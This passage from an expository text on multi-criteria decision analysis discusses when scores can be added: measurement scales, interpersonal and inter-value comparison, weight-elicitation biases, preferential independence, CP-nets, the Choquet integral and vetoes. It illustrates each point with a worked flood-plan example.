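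### Should the client's answers decide the rule?

Some specialists think one rule is right whatever the client says. They hold that the axioms of utility theory describe coherent preferences, and that a client whose answers violate them should reconsider. Roy and Bouyssou find this attitude behind most studies that use utilities. Leonard Savage applied it to his own preferences. When the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices between gambles, Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle. After thinking again, he decided he had made a mistake and changed one answer.

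A fixed rule also makes it harder for the analyst to steer the result. Without one, she can declare the flood-plan scores unreliable and use Kemeny's rule if she favours plan a, or use Borda's rule if she favours b. Agreeing on the answers to the checks before calculating any results would limit this freedom, but she could still choose between the two rules because both are compatible with the same answers.

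Savage could also have kept his original answers and rejected the principle. Roy and Słowiński argue that someone can accept each axiom separately without accepting everything that follows from them together. They suggest that this explains why supporters of utility theory, including some of its founders, answered Allais's questions in ways that conflicted with the theory.

Roy and Bouyssou have a different objection. Utility theory represents a complete and coherent set of preferences that the client is assumed to have already. In most organisations, they say, no single decision-maker has such preferences, and the analyst helps to construct them. A group may still choose to construct preferences that satisfy the axioms, but it needs a reason other than that the axioms describe what it already prefers. Those who believe in one right rule also disagree about whether it is majority voting,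 as Condorcet's followers hold, or ranking by total utility, as Harsanyi's do.

The practical disagreement is clearest when a client can rank the alternatives but can't say how large the gaps between them are. Colorni and Tsoukiàs would have the analyst use a rule that needs only orderings. A defender of adding would have the analyst question the client further to get scores to add. The extra questions are worthwhile if the client has strengths of preference that good questions can reveal. Otherwise, they will produce numbers that depend on how the analyst asked them.

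## Whether preference differences can be measured and put on one scale

Adding the flood-plan scores is justified only if they pass the first two checks of Colorni and Tsoukiàs. The gaps between scores within each row must be meaningful, and the analyst must be able to compare those gaps across rows. Whether the scores pass depends on how freely she could change the numbers without losing information.

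### Types of scale

A temperature has one number in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and both are correct. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes of this kind that they allow. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) defines three of his types:

- An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order.
- An interval scale allows every score x to become rx + s, with the same positive r and the same s throughout. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is such a change.
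- A ratio scale allows x to become only rx, because its zero is fixed. Length and mass are examples.

A statement is meaningful if no allowed change of scale alters whether it is true. It isn't meaningful to say that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. Their average is meaningful, since 15°C and 59°F are the same temperature. On an interval scale, ratios of gaps also stay the same. In source 3's scores, c is 40 points above a, and a is 50 points above b. Tripling the scores makes the gaps 120 and 150, which are still in the ratio 4 to 5.

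*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) explains how to look for a suitable formula by requiring every allowed change in the inputs to produce an allowed change in the result, then solving the equation that follows. Homes protected per euro passes this test because changing the currency multiplies every plan's figure by the same number. But a formula that passes can still be a poor guide. This one ranks protecting 60 homes for €1 million above protecting 500 for €10 million, though the town may well prefer to protect the 500.

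### Two ways to change the winner

Suppose source 1 can only put the plans in order. Its scores of 100, 90, 40 and 0 for a, b, d and c then contain the same information as 100, 41, 40 and 0. But b beats a by 200 to 160 with the original scores and loses by 151 to 160 with the new ones. The statement that b has the highest total is therefore not meaningful, because its truth changes even though no source's preferences have.

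Now suppose the gaps are meaningful within each row, but the rows have no common unit. The analyst may then triple source 3's scores and leave the others unchanged.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 3, original | 60 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Source 3, tripled | 180 | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| Original total | 160 | 200 | 130 | 100 |
| New total | 280 | 220 | 330 | 100 |

Plan c rises from third place to first, and b falls from first to third. If the analyst can rescale each row separately, the only comparison that holds under every rescaling is b's dominance over d.

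*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that averaging makes sense only if the scale is not too arbitrary, whereas a median requires only an order. Medians avoid the problem when everyone uses the same scale, as when several experts estimate one temperature, but they don't help with three sources that each have a separate order. The median scores of the flood plans are 90 for b, 60 for a, 40 for d and 30 for c. If source 1's score for b drops from 90 to 41, b's median also drops to 41, and a takes the lead.

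### Asking how much better

The simplest way to measure a preference difference is to ask about it. Smith and Dyer use the example of a doctor who is comparing job offers and scores five cities as places to live: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If her scores measure strength of preference, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago, by 40 points to 15. In general, a function v measures strength of preference if

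v(x) − v(y) ≥ v(z) − v(w)

exactly when going from y to x is at least as big an improvement as going from w to z.

Some economists doubt that this question has a clear meaning. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if asked to compare two improvements this way, he would ask what the question meant. The doctor can choose between Boston and Chicago, but she will never have to choose between moving from Boston to San Francisco and moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago, because she can't start in both places. Dyer replies that people are quite willing to make such comparisons, but their willingness doesn't show that their answers measure anything stable.

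A more concrete approach is to price preference differences in money. If the doctor is indifferent between earning $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 a year to her. The analyst can price every city this way and compare the gaps in dollars. But this works only if the doctor would pay the same amount for a given city at any salary. If she would pay more for San Francisco when she earned more, a dollar doesn't measure the same improvement at every income. In public projects, the expert on one value may also have no involvement with the budget.

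The questions about Thierry's sports cars match gaps in acceleration to a gap in price. The two checks therefore partly overlap, because the same answers give the analyst both the gaps and the common unit.

### Why lotteries measure something else

Colorni and Tsoukiàs's proof that an analyst can derive strength of preference relies on utilities from lotteries, which can differ from how a client compares improvements directly. Suppose a client regards each extra home protected as an equal improvement. On a scale from 0 for no homes to 100 for 100 homes, protecting 36 homes then has a value of 36. But she dislikes risk, and she is indifferent between protecting 36 homes for certain and a plan with a 60% chance of protecting 100 homes and a 40% chance of protecting none. That gives 36 homes a utility of 60. If these utilities measured strength of preference, the first 36 homes would matter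 more to her than the other 64, by 60 points to 40, even though she considers them the smaller improvement, by 36 to 64, when she compares the two directly.

So the two methods can disagree about which of two improvements is larger. The proof shows that choices between lotteries fix an order of differences, but not that the client would give the same order if asked about strength of preference. Greaves holds that the size of a gain had no settled meaning before decision theory. Someone who agrees could define it as the difference in utility, but then the client passes the first check partly because of how the analyst has defined the size of a gain.

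Many decision analysts distinguish value functions from utility functions. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, which Dyer and Rakesh Sarin published in 1979, derives an interval scale from preference differences between outcomes that are certain. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* calls the two approaches fundamentally different and presents differences in how people respond to them. Theorems about utilities also don't automatically hold for measurable values. Dyer and Sarin adapted one such theorem, and *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions* later showed that their version needed an extra condition.

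The analyst's choice of function depends on the decision. If the sources are scenarios, the client is choosing between risky plans, so the numbers should reflect her attitude to risk. If they are values or stakeholders and the outcomes are certain, Maskin's doubt about counting attitudes to risk applies. For the flood plans, the choice of function may not matter. If the scores are utilities and every source has the same attitude to risk as the client in the example, squaring each score and dividing by 100 gives the strengths of preference. The totals are then 182 for b, 136 for a, 109 for c and 52 for d, so the ranking stays the same.

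### Comparing gains between people

Even if farmers and shopkeepers can each say how strongly they prefer one plan to another, the analyst may be unable to compare the farmers' gain with the shopkeepers' loss. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. He concluded that such comparisons are value judgements, not science. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that human psychology is similar enough for this to work.

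Robbins's argument may rule out too much, since no observation proves that other people feel pain at all, yet people accept that they do. But it is much easier to be sure that someone is in pain than to say that her pain is 1.6 times as bad as one's own, and a recommendation can depend on such a figure.

In *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, Dyer and Sarin (1979) suggest that using strength of preference makes comparisons between people easier. One reason is that people's attitudes to risk no longer affect their scores. The analyst still has to decide how many of one person's points equal one of another's. Willingness to pay provides a way to convert them, but a rich person may offer more than a poor person for a smaller benefit.

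In the 1970s, economists worked out which rules each kind of comparison permits. They required a rule to handle every possible set of scores, respect unanimous preferences and compare any two alternatives using only information about those two. For the table below, the rule must also treat people alike where possible.

| What the analyst can compare between people | Changes allowed | Rules that remain |
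|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each person has only an order | A separate increasing change for each person | One person's strict preferences always prevail |
| Nothing, but each person's gaps are meaningful | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | One person's strict preferences always prevail |
| Gaps | One multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Add up the scores |
| Levels | One increasing change for everyone | Follow the score in a fixed position, such as the lowest or the median |
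| Gaps and levels | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Either of the above, and some mixtures |

Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the size of each person's preference differences does not help unless the analyst can also make comparisons between people. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if these differences are comparable between people, the only rule left is to sum everyone's utilities. Gevers in 1979 and Kevin Roberts in 1980 separately published the result for comparable utility levels. The theorems don't prove that comparisons between people are unavoidable, because one can give up another requirement instead. Borda's rule, for example, uses information about other alternatives when ranking any two.

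Comparing levels means saying who is worse off, without saying by how much. The lowest-score rule, which selects the plan with the highest minimum score, selects b, whose lowest score is 10, while every other plan gives some source 0. This rule and the sum are sensitive to different changes. Adding 500 to all of source 1's scores doesn't change the ranking by totals, but it raises c's lowest score to 30 while b's stays at 10, so the lowest-score rule now selects c.

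Colorni and Tsoukiàs's first two checks ask only about differences, so an analyst who follows them could overlook comparable levels. For the flood plans, levels would be enough to identify the best plan. Arrange each plan's scores from lowest to highest:

- b: 10, 90, 100
- a: 0, 60, 100
- d: 0, 40, 60
- c: 0, 30, 100

Plan b is at least as high as every other plan in every position. A rule that treats the sources alike and never counts a higher score against a plan can't rank another plan above b, however the analyst stretches the common scale. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed this kind of comparison in 1966. To use it, the town would have to believe that a score of 10 from one source is better than a score of 0 from another, and giving every source's worst plan a 0 doesn't establish this.

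### Comparing gains between values

Some people who will compare a farmer's loss with a shopkeeper's gain refuse to put a price on a life or a landscape. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Joseph Raz gave two arguments for incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The first concerns cases where a client can't choose between two flats, and still can't after one becomes ten euros cheaper. If a precise common scale measured both flats, the client's initial indecision would mean that they tied, and ten euros would break the tie. The second argument is that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it, so that someone who would name a price for dropping a friend doesn't value the friendship in the usual way.

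John Broome replies to the argument from small improvements that the comparison may be vague. If so, the client has no exact exchange rate, but she may still have a rough one, and the analyst can work with a range of weights. Ruth Chang argues that very different things must be comparable, because Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from that sculptor to Michelangelo, and it seems implausible that one small step could make the comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", which is different from a tie. This may show that a client can compare two alternatives, but it gives the analyst no unit for adding their scores.

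The usual reply to people who refuse to make trade-offs is that a limited budget forces them to. A town that spends €10 million to save a life on one project but won't spend €1 million to save one on another could save more lives with the same money. This is a good reason to be consistent when the projects differ only in cost and lives saved, but it is less convincing when they also differ in who bears the risk or who is responsible for it, because the town may then have been paying for something besides saving lives.

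An analyst can test a client's exchange rate by asking for it in both directions. If the client says that protecting 100 homes is worth €5 million, the analyst can later ask her how many homes would justify spending €5 million. An answer near 100 suggests that she has a usable rate. If she says 40 on one day and 300 on another, the analyst should either use a wide range of rates or accept that the answer to the second check is no.

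### Calculating the unit from the scores

*Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (Wolfert, 2026) claims to find a common unit by calculation. It builds on Jonathan Barzilai's theory of preference measurement, in which preferences have no absolute zero and only ratios of preference differences are meaningful. Wolfert uses a choice between two jobs to show what can go wrong when this is ignored. Job A scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays €50,000, and job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. With weights of 0.6 for growth and 0.4 for salary, A has the higher weighted average. If the analyst enters the salaries in thousands of euros, B has the higher average.

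Wolfert's solution is to replace each score p with a z-score,

z = (p − μ) ÷ σ

where μ is the average of that source's scores and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the z-scores, which Wolfert says is the only valid way to combine preferences. With equal weights, the flood plans get 0.47 for b, 0.07 for a, −0.16 for c and −0.38 for d. Tripling source 3's scores changes none of these figures, because its standard deviation triples too.

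The premise is correct for interval-scale scores, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If only ratios of gaps within each source are meaningful, the scores don't show how a gap in one source compares with a gap in another. Dividing by the standard deviation sets that comparison by convention, and the result depends on which alternatives are on the list.

Suppose the town drops c and d. With two plans left, every z-score is 1 or −1, whatever the gap between the original scores. Source 2's 100-point preference for b counts no more than source 1's 10-point preference for a, so a wins by two sources to one. The method is supposed to preserve preference differences, but here it amounts to majority voting. Wolfert accepts a similar result in an example with two designs and equal weights. One design is ahead by 0.2 on quality and the other by 0.4 on safety, yet the two tie.

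The job example has a simpler explanation. If a euro has a weight of 0.4, a thousand euros should have a weight of 400, and with that change A wins in both units. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns of the same mistake, because the ranking depends on the scoring scales if the weights stay constant. The weights still have to come from a client who can say what a unit is worth to her.

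### Whether people can supply the weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested whether people adjust weights correctly when an attribute's range changes. They asked 24 students to score five apartments on six attributes and weight the attributes, then to do the same for five possible gas plant sites. The instructions told them to take the ranges into account. The researchers then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute in each problem, for example by changing the worst apartment's 20 break-ins a year to 15, and asked for new weights. Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 produced 40 sets of new weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction and only one was exactly right.

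Most of the required changes were small, so random variation could have hidden some real adjustment. The second experiment made the task easier. The students saw three cars with mileages of 30, 20 and 10 miles per gallon, and were told that the experimenter weighted mileage over car weight by 2:1. The mileages then doubled to 60, 40 and 20, while their scores stayed at 100, 50 and 0. Each point now covered twice as many miles per gallon, so the ratio should have risen to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 said the weights should not change, and five gave the right answer. Another 35 students were told that the weights should change, and only seven moved them in the right direction.

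Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people think of importance as a lasting property of an attribute, like the importance of money in their lives, and have some typical range in mind. If so, the students' answers could be sensible but still the wrong numbers to put into the formula.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares studies using an index that is 0 if people don't adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes and 1 if they adjust them correctly. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing questions and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. The average in von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) was 0.34.

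How much the remaining error matters depends on the decision. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in only three of 40 cases. Monat constructs a case in which the error is serious. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives 0.1 each to mileage, performance and style. An Accord costs $16,100 and is the best of three cars on everything except price. A Cavalier costs $15,900 and is the worst, or tied for worst, on everything else. If each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the Cavalier beats the Accord by 7 to 3 because of a $200 difference. If the buyer fully adjusts the weights, the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But if the buyer adjusts them only as far as an index of 0.62 implies, the Cavalier still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

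Monat recommends fixing the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the client can reasonably imagine, instead of the best and worst among the options available. For a buyer who would give a television 10 points at $4,000 and none at $6,000, sets costing $5,050 and $5,200 score 4.75 and 4. On a scale that covers only the sets on offer, they would score 10 and 0. Scores on Monat's scale stay the same when the options change, unlike Wolfert's. The buyer still has to weight price with the range from $4,000 to $6,000 in mind, and Monat's proposal to use ordinary importance ratings assumes that she already does.

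Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the values. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people tended to give more weight to objectives described in more detail. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that this happens because people start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them and then adjust too little. A value that appears as two items would therefore start with two shares.

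The evidence about individuals is less clear. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. Training may help some people more than others. When students and local residents weighted goals for managing a lake and river system, nearly all the residents gave a goal more weight when it had more parts, but most students avoided this bias.

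For the flood plans, splitting one value could change the recommendation. Suppose source 3 is the look of the riverbank, and the analyst divides it into the view from the town and the view from the water, with the same scores for both. If the client gives all four items equal weight, source 3 gets half the total weight instead of a third. Plan c then wins with 57.5 points, ahead of a with 55 and b with 52.5. If the client notices this and moves source 3's share halfway back to a third, b leads again.

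## Whether preferences under one source depend on another

Suppose a diner prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, an example that *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) describes as common. An analyst who treats the dish and the wine as two sources needs a single ordering of the wines, but the diner doesn't have one because her preference depends on the dish. Better scores or weights wouldn't solve this problem, which is why Colorni and Tsoukiàs make this dependence their third check.

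### Preferential independence

A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the client's preferences over its levels stay the same wherever the analyst fixes the others. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, write x₁ and x₂ for two combinations of levels within the group, and y₁ and y₂ for two combinations of the rest. Independence then requires, for all such combinations, that

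x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂.

The condition can hold in one direction only. If the diner prefers meat to fish with either wine, her preference over dishes is independent of the wine, though her preference over wines still depends on the dish. (Arrow's condition of the same name, discussed later, is about other alternatives, not other attributes.)

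An additive model requires independence for every group of attributes, not just for each attribute. A town may always want more hours of flood warning, more rescue boats and lower costs. But warning is more useful when there are boats to move people, so the town might pay €1 million for an extra hour if it has ten boats and only €200,000 if it has none. The trade-off between warning and cost depends on the number of boats, so no sum of three separate functions can represent the town's preferences. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) states that an additive function exists if and only if the criteria are mutually independent, but this omits the other conditions given earlier.

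Colorni and Tsoukiàs define independence differently. They take the statement that x is at least as good as y under one source and the same statement under another, and call the preferences conditional if a logical rule connects the two. Taken literally, this definition does not cover the diner's problem. Two meals with the same dish tie under the dish source, whether the dish is meat or fish. But the better wine is red with one dish and white with the other, so no rule can derive the wine comparison from the dish comparison.

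Their definition can also find dependence where the standard one finds none. Suppose every plan that floods fewer homes also costs the insurer less. One comparison then implies the other, so their definition finds dependence. But the client may still prefer lower payouts at any fixed number of flooded homes, in which case the standard definition finds that the preference about payouts doesn't depend on flooding. Since the third check is meant to show whether a linear model is suitable, the analyst should test for the standard condition.

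### Questions for the client

Imagining two alternatives that differ in only one attribute, as described at the start, shows whether that attribute belongs in the comparison. In an example from Colorni and Tsoukiàs, a hospital may know a patient's height and address but usually needs only the symptoms to choose a department.

Whether a dimension affects preferences can depend on what the analyst holds fixed. A diner may not care about the colour of the wine if she is eating mushroom risotto. An analyst who asked only about risotto would then drop wine colour, even if it matters to her with other dishes. Bouyssou and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting a dimension as essential if it makes a difference for at least one combination of values of the other dimensions.

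To look for dependence, the analyst can ask:

- Which other attributes could change your preference on this one?
- Which level do you prefer when everything else is at its best? What about when everything else is at its worst?
- How much would you pay for this improvement, and would that change if a third attribute were different?
- Are these two improvements worth more together than separately, or less?

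The second question can reveal a reversal, as in the wine example. The third can reveal a change in a trade-off, as in the boat example. The consultants in the nuclear siting study asked this third kind of question about salmon and cost.

### Counting one concern twice

Sources can pass all these tests and still overlap. Suppose a town judges flood plans by their cost, the number of homes flooded and the insurance payouts. The client values protecting 100 homes at €15 million, of which €10 million is for avoided repairs and €5 million for avoided distress. If she then values the lower payouts at €10 million, the analyst counts the avoided repairs twice and puts the plan's benefits at €25 million instead of €15 million. A wall costing €20 million would wrongly look worthwhile.

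Her preferences may be independent throughout, and both attributes would matter to her if the plans were otherwise identical. The mistake is counting the repairs in both figures. The analyst can find it by asking why each source matters and what the client included when she valued it.

Colorni and Tsoukiàs describe a different kind of overlap, in which someone choosing items to carry finds a second item less useful because it is similar to the first. A hiker may value a torch and a headlamp at €20 each but at only €25 together. The analyst can't correct this by removing a repeated cost, because the value of one item depends on whether the hiker has the other.

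### Changing the sources

The simplest remedy is to redefine the sources. The analyst could replace the colour of the wine with how well the wine suits the dish, since the diner prefers a better match whatever she eats. For the flood plans, the analyst could count distress separately from repairs. Bouyssou and colleagues report that many specialists, including Keeney and Roy, think failures of independence almost always come from a poor choice of dimensions.

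But some reasonable preferences violate independence even when the dimensions are clear. Bouyssou and colleagues describe schedules that planners judge by their least satisfied constraint. If two schedules both score 0.6 on the first constraint, and score 0.5 and 0.7 on the second, their lowest scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the schedule that scores 0.7 is better. If the shared score falls to 0.3, both schedules have a lowest score of 0.3, so they tie. Redefining the dimensions can also hide the difficult judgement, because someone still has to say how well each wine suits each dish.

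Another remedy is to combine the dependent sources in a single step. The diner could rank the four combinations of dish and wine, and the analyst could then treat the meal as one source alongside price. The same remedy applies when one dimension of Colorni and Tsoukiàs's cube depends on another (see a later section). The drawback is the number of combinations, since five dishes and six wines would give the diner 30 meals to rank.

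### Conditional preferences

Boutilier and colleagues designed the conditional preference network, or CP-net, to reduce this work. For each attribute, the client names the others that can affect her preference, which are its "parents". She then orders the attribute's levels for each combination of the parents' levels, all else being equal. One of their examples is a dinner with three choices:

| Choice | Parent | Preference |
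|---|---|---|
| Main course | None | Meat over fish |
| Soup | Main course | Fish soup before meat, vegetable soup before fish |
| Wine | Soup | White with fish soup, red with vegetable soup |

To find the best dinner, the analyst starts with the choice that has no parent and works down. The client prefers meat. With meat she should have fish soup, and with fish soup she should have white wine.

To compare two dinners, the analyst looks for a series of single changes, each an improvement, that leads from one to the other. If the first dinner is fish, vegetable soup and red wine, the client would prefer to change the main course to meat, then the soup to fish soup, then the wine to white. The dinner of meat, fish soup and white wine is therefore better than the first.

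The five statements in the table settle 27 of the 28 comparisons between the eight possible dinners. They do not rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first has the better main course and the second has the better wine for the soup, but no series of improvements leads from one to the other.

CP-nets save less effort when an attribute has many parents. In another example, the preferred colour of a shirt depends on both the jacket and the trousers, so the client has to consider four combinations of jacket and trousers. With ten two-level parents, she would have to consider 1,024 combinations.

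According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), finding the best outcome takes only linear time if the network has no cycles, but comparing two given outcomes is NP-hard even then. No known method makes that comparison quickly for every large network.

A CP-net also leaves most trade-offs unresolved. If the client prefers a safer plan at any given price and a cheaper plan at any given level of safety, the network can't rank a safe, expensive plan against a risky, cheap one. The analyst can use a CP-net to represent conditional preferences, but still needs another way to resolve conflicts between values.

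### Weights for combinations of values

The Choquet integral can represent interactions when the sources have scores. It replaces the weight for each value with a capacity, μ, which assigns a number to every group of values. The empty group gets 0, the group of all values gets 1, and adding a value to a group never lowers its number.

Abastante, Corrente and colleagues (2017), in *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral*, give the formula. Arrange an alternative's scores from lowest to highest as g₁, …, gₙ, and let Nⱼ be the group of values with scores in position j or above. Then

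C = g₁μ(N₁) + (g₂ − g₁)μ(N₂) + … + (gₙ − gₙ₋₁)μ(Nₙ)

Suppose two values each have a capacity of 0.3 alone and a capacity of 1 together. An alternative scores 80 on one value and 20 on the other. It reaches 20 on both, which contributes 20 × 1 = 20. The remaining 60 points are on one value only and contribute 60 × 0.3 = 18, for a total of 38. An alternative that scores 50 on both values gets 50, so it ranks higher, whereas a plain average would give both alternatives 50.

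Here the values interact positively, because the capacity of the pair is greater than the sum of the separate capacities. If each value instead had a capacity of 0.7 alone, the interaction would be negative and the uneven alternative would win by 62 to 50. Negative interaction suits overlapping values, where doing well on one provides most of the benefit of doing well on both. If the separate capacities add up to 1, the result is an ordinary weighted average.

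Overlap could change the recommendation for the flood plans. Suppose each source has a capacity of 0.4 alone, sources 1 and 2 together have only 0.6, and each of the other pairs has 0.8. A plan's score is then 0.4 times its total, minus 0.2 times the lower of its scores under sources 1 and 2. Plan b gets 80 − 18 = 62 and plan a gets 64 − 0 = 64, so a now ranks first. Plan b falls behind because it does well under both sources 1 and 2, and the model no longer counts both scores in full.

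The Choquet integral can't represent the diner's preferences over wine colours, because each wine must have the same score whatever the dish, and a higher score never makes an alternative worse. The model can vary how much an improvement matters, but it can't make an improvement count against an alternative.

This model, like the lowest-score rule, compares levels across sources, so it needs a stronger common scale than addition does. Adding 30 points to every alternative's second score would turn (80, 20) and (50, 50) into (80, 50) and (50, 80). With capacities of 0.3, both alternatives would then get 59, although the second was ahead before. An analyst could therefore find that preference differences are measurable and comparable, discover an interaction, and still lack the information to use the model.

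### Whether the added detail is worth it

A full capacity over ten values has 1,022 numbers to determine. Analysts usually allow interactions only between pairs, which reduces the count to 55, using the formula n(n + 1)/2 from *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022). The value functions that produce the scores may also have to be learned. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) explains that learning them together with the capacity is a difficult optimisation problem, whereas an additive model needs only linear programming. The value functions and the capacity are also hard to separate, because a change in one can look like a change in the other.

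Modelling interactions between criteria seems to improve accuracy only modestly. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) reports tests of how accurately models classified new cases in nine public datasets. Adding interactions to an additive model improved accuracy on all nine, by between 0.8 and 4.0 percentage points and by 2.3 on average. But the additive model was already 2.9 points better on average than UTADIS, an older additive method, so better fitting helped more than interactions did. The paper also reports only the most accurate variant of each model, and more variants were tried with interactions than without, which may exaggerate the gain.

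A Choquet model beat the new additive model on only five of the nine datasets. The researchers attribute this to the Choquet model's need for all the criteria to be on one scale, which they met by assuming that every value function had the same form.

An interaction that improves a model's fit may not describe how anyone thinks. The same researchers modelled the Polish science ministry's classification of research units. For the humanities and social sciences, their best additive model was 95.6% accurate, and two models with different formulas for interaction reached 96.0% and 95.9%. One had negative interactions between scientific activity and material effects, and between scientific potential and non-material effects. The other had neither of these, but had a positive interaction between scientific activity and non-material effects and a negative one between scientific potential and material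 effects. An analyst would therefore have little reason to tell the ministry that either model describes its preferences.

The nine datasets also had between 120 and 1,728 cases, far more than most clients could judge. When a client gives only a few answers, a flexible model may fit them because it can fit almost anything. In *On the expressiveness of the additive value function and the Choquet integral*, Meyer and Pirlot (2012) drew rankings at random and checked which models could reproduce them. If a model can reproduce most random rankings of the same size as a client's, its fit to her ranking is weak evidence that it describes her preferences.

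Applications can take a lot of work. Abastante and colleagues needed eight meetings between September 2015 and June 2016 to rank 21 social housing projects in Piedmont on ten criteria. Only one meeting covered interactions between criteria, and it covered other topics too. The standard form of their method would have required 1,890 pairwise comparisons to build a common scale, or about 31 hours at one a minute, so they asked the experts to rate the projects and compare only a few reference levels. They also used robust ordinal regression to avoid choosing a single capacity.

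An interaction model is most useful when the client can explain the interaction and accounting for it could change the recommendation. The town's preference for having both boats and warning meets the first condition. If the client can't explain an interaction, a small improvement in fit is a poor reason to ask for dozens more parameters.

### Inferring which criteria matter

Another way to simplify a model is to use fewer criteria. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, argue that people can't attend to every criterion on a long list, and try to infer which ones the client used. Their method looks for an additive value function that reproduces the client's comparisons with few criteria, and in which the value function for each criterion is close to a straight line.

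A made-up example illustrates the method with ten suppliers, ten criteria and eight comparisons by an expert. Two criteria, green image and pollution, are enough to reproduce all eight answers. With four criteria, the value functions can be linear. The same four suppliers lead in every solution compared, but the top supplier changes when the method favors linearity more strongly.

The answers don't determine which criteria the expert used. In the main analysis, 17 sets of criteria reproduce the answers with no unnecessary criteria. Every criterion belongs to at least one of these sets, but none belongs to all of them. Zhou and colleagues treat a criterion that appears in more sets as more likely to have influenced the expert. Pollution appears in 13 sets and green image in only three, so they consider green image one of the least likely.

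That conclusion is doubtful, because the three sets containing green image are the only ones with two criteria. Green image explains so much that one other criterion completes the set, and adding more would make some criterion unnecessary. Counting sets can therefore penalise a criterion for being informative. The method also assumes an additive function, so it might select an extra criterion to compensate for an interaction that the function can't represent. The analyst could instead ask the expert to choose between two suppliers that differ only in green image, and repeat the question with different levels of the other criteria.

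## Whether one strong objection can block a conclusion

Even if the sources for the flood plans are independent, the client may think that a bad enough result under one of them should stop the town from calling a plan at least as good as another, however well it does under the others. The fourth check is whether she has reasons of this kind against a conclusion, rather than just too few reasons for it. For example, only source 2 ranks d above a, so the claim that d is better lacks support. Two of the three sources support the claim that a is better than b, but there is a strong reason against it because source 2 scores a 100 points below b.

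### The case for a veto

Öztürk and Tsoukiàs compare two applicants for a master's course in artificial intelligence in *Aggregating Preferences with Positive and Negative Reasons*. One has good grades in everything except mathematics. The other has average grades throughout, so she is worse in most subjects but clearly better in mathematics. Averaging the grades may rank the two equally, although their profiles are very different. Majority rule across subjects favours the first applicant, however weak her mathematics. Giving mathematics more weight changes nothing until mathematics alone can decide the comparison, and then the second applicant wins, which also seems wrong. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs conclude that the two are incomparable.

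Giving a source more weight increases its power to block a conclusion but also its power to establish the opposite one, whereas a veto only lets it block. *From Concordance / Discordance to the Modelling of Positive and Negative Reasons*, by Tsoukiàs, Perny and Vincke, illustrates this difference with examples from politics. A government with a small majority may soften a law because the opposition mobilises against it, even though the opposition could not pass a law of its own. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

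The Security Council is a weaker example than it looks, because ordinary weights can reproduce its rule when every member votes yes or no. Each permanent member gets 7 votes, each other member gets 1, and a resolution needs 39 of the 45. If one permanent member votes no, the others have at most 38 votes and the resolution fails. But weights can't reproduce a veto that applies only when a source's loss is large, as in the mathematics example.

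Adding scores takes account of large losses, but it allows enough small gains to outweigh them. Suppose a plan floods one farm and saves every other household €20 a year. If each saving has the same small positive value and the loss of the farm has a finite negative one, the plan's total score will be positive once there are enough households. Someone who thinks no number of small savings could justify flooding the farm can't express this by giving the farm more weight, because that only raises the number of households required.

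### How ELECTRE applies it

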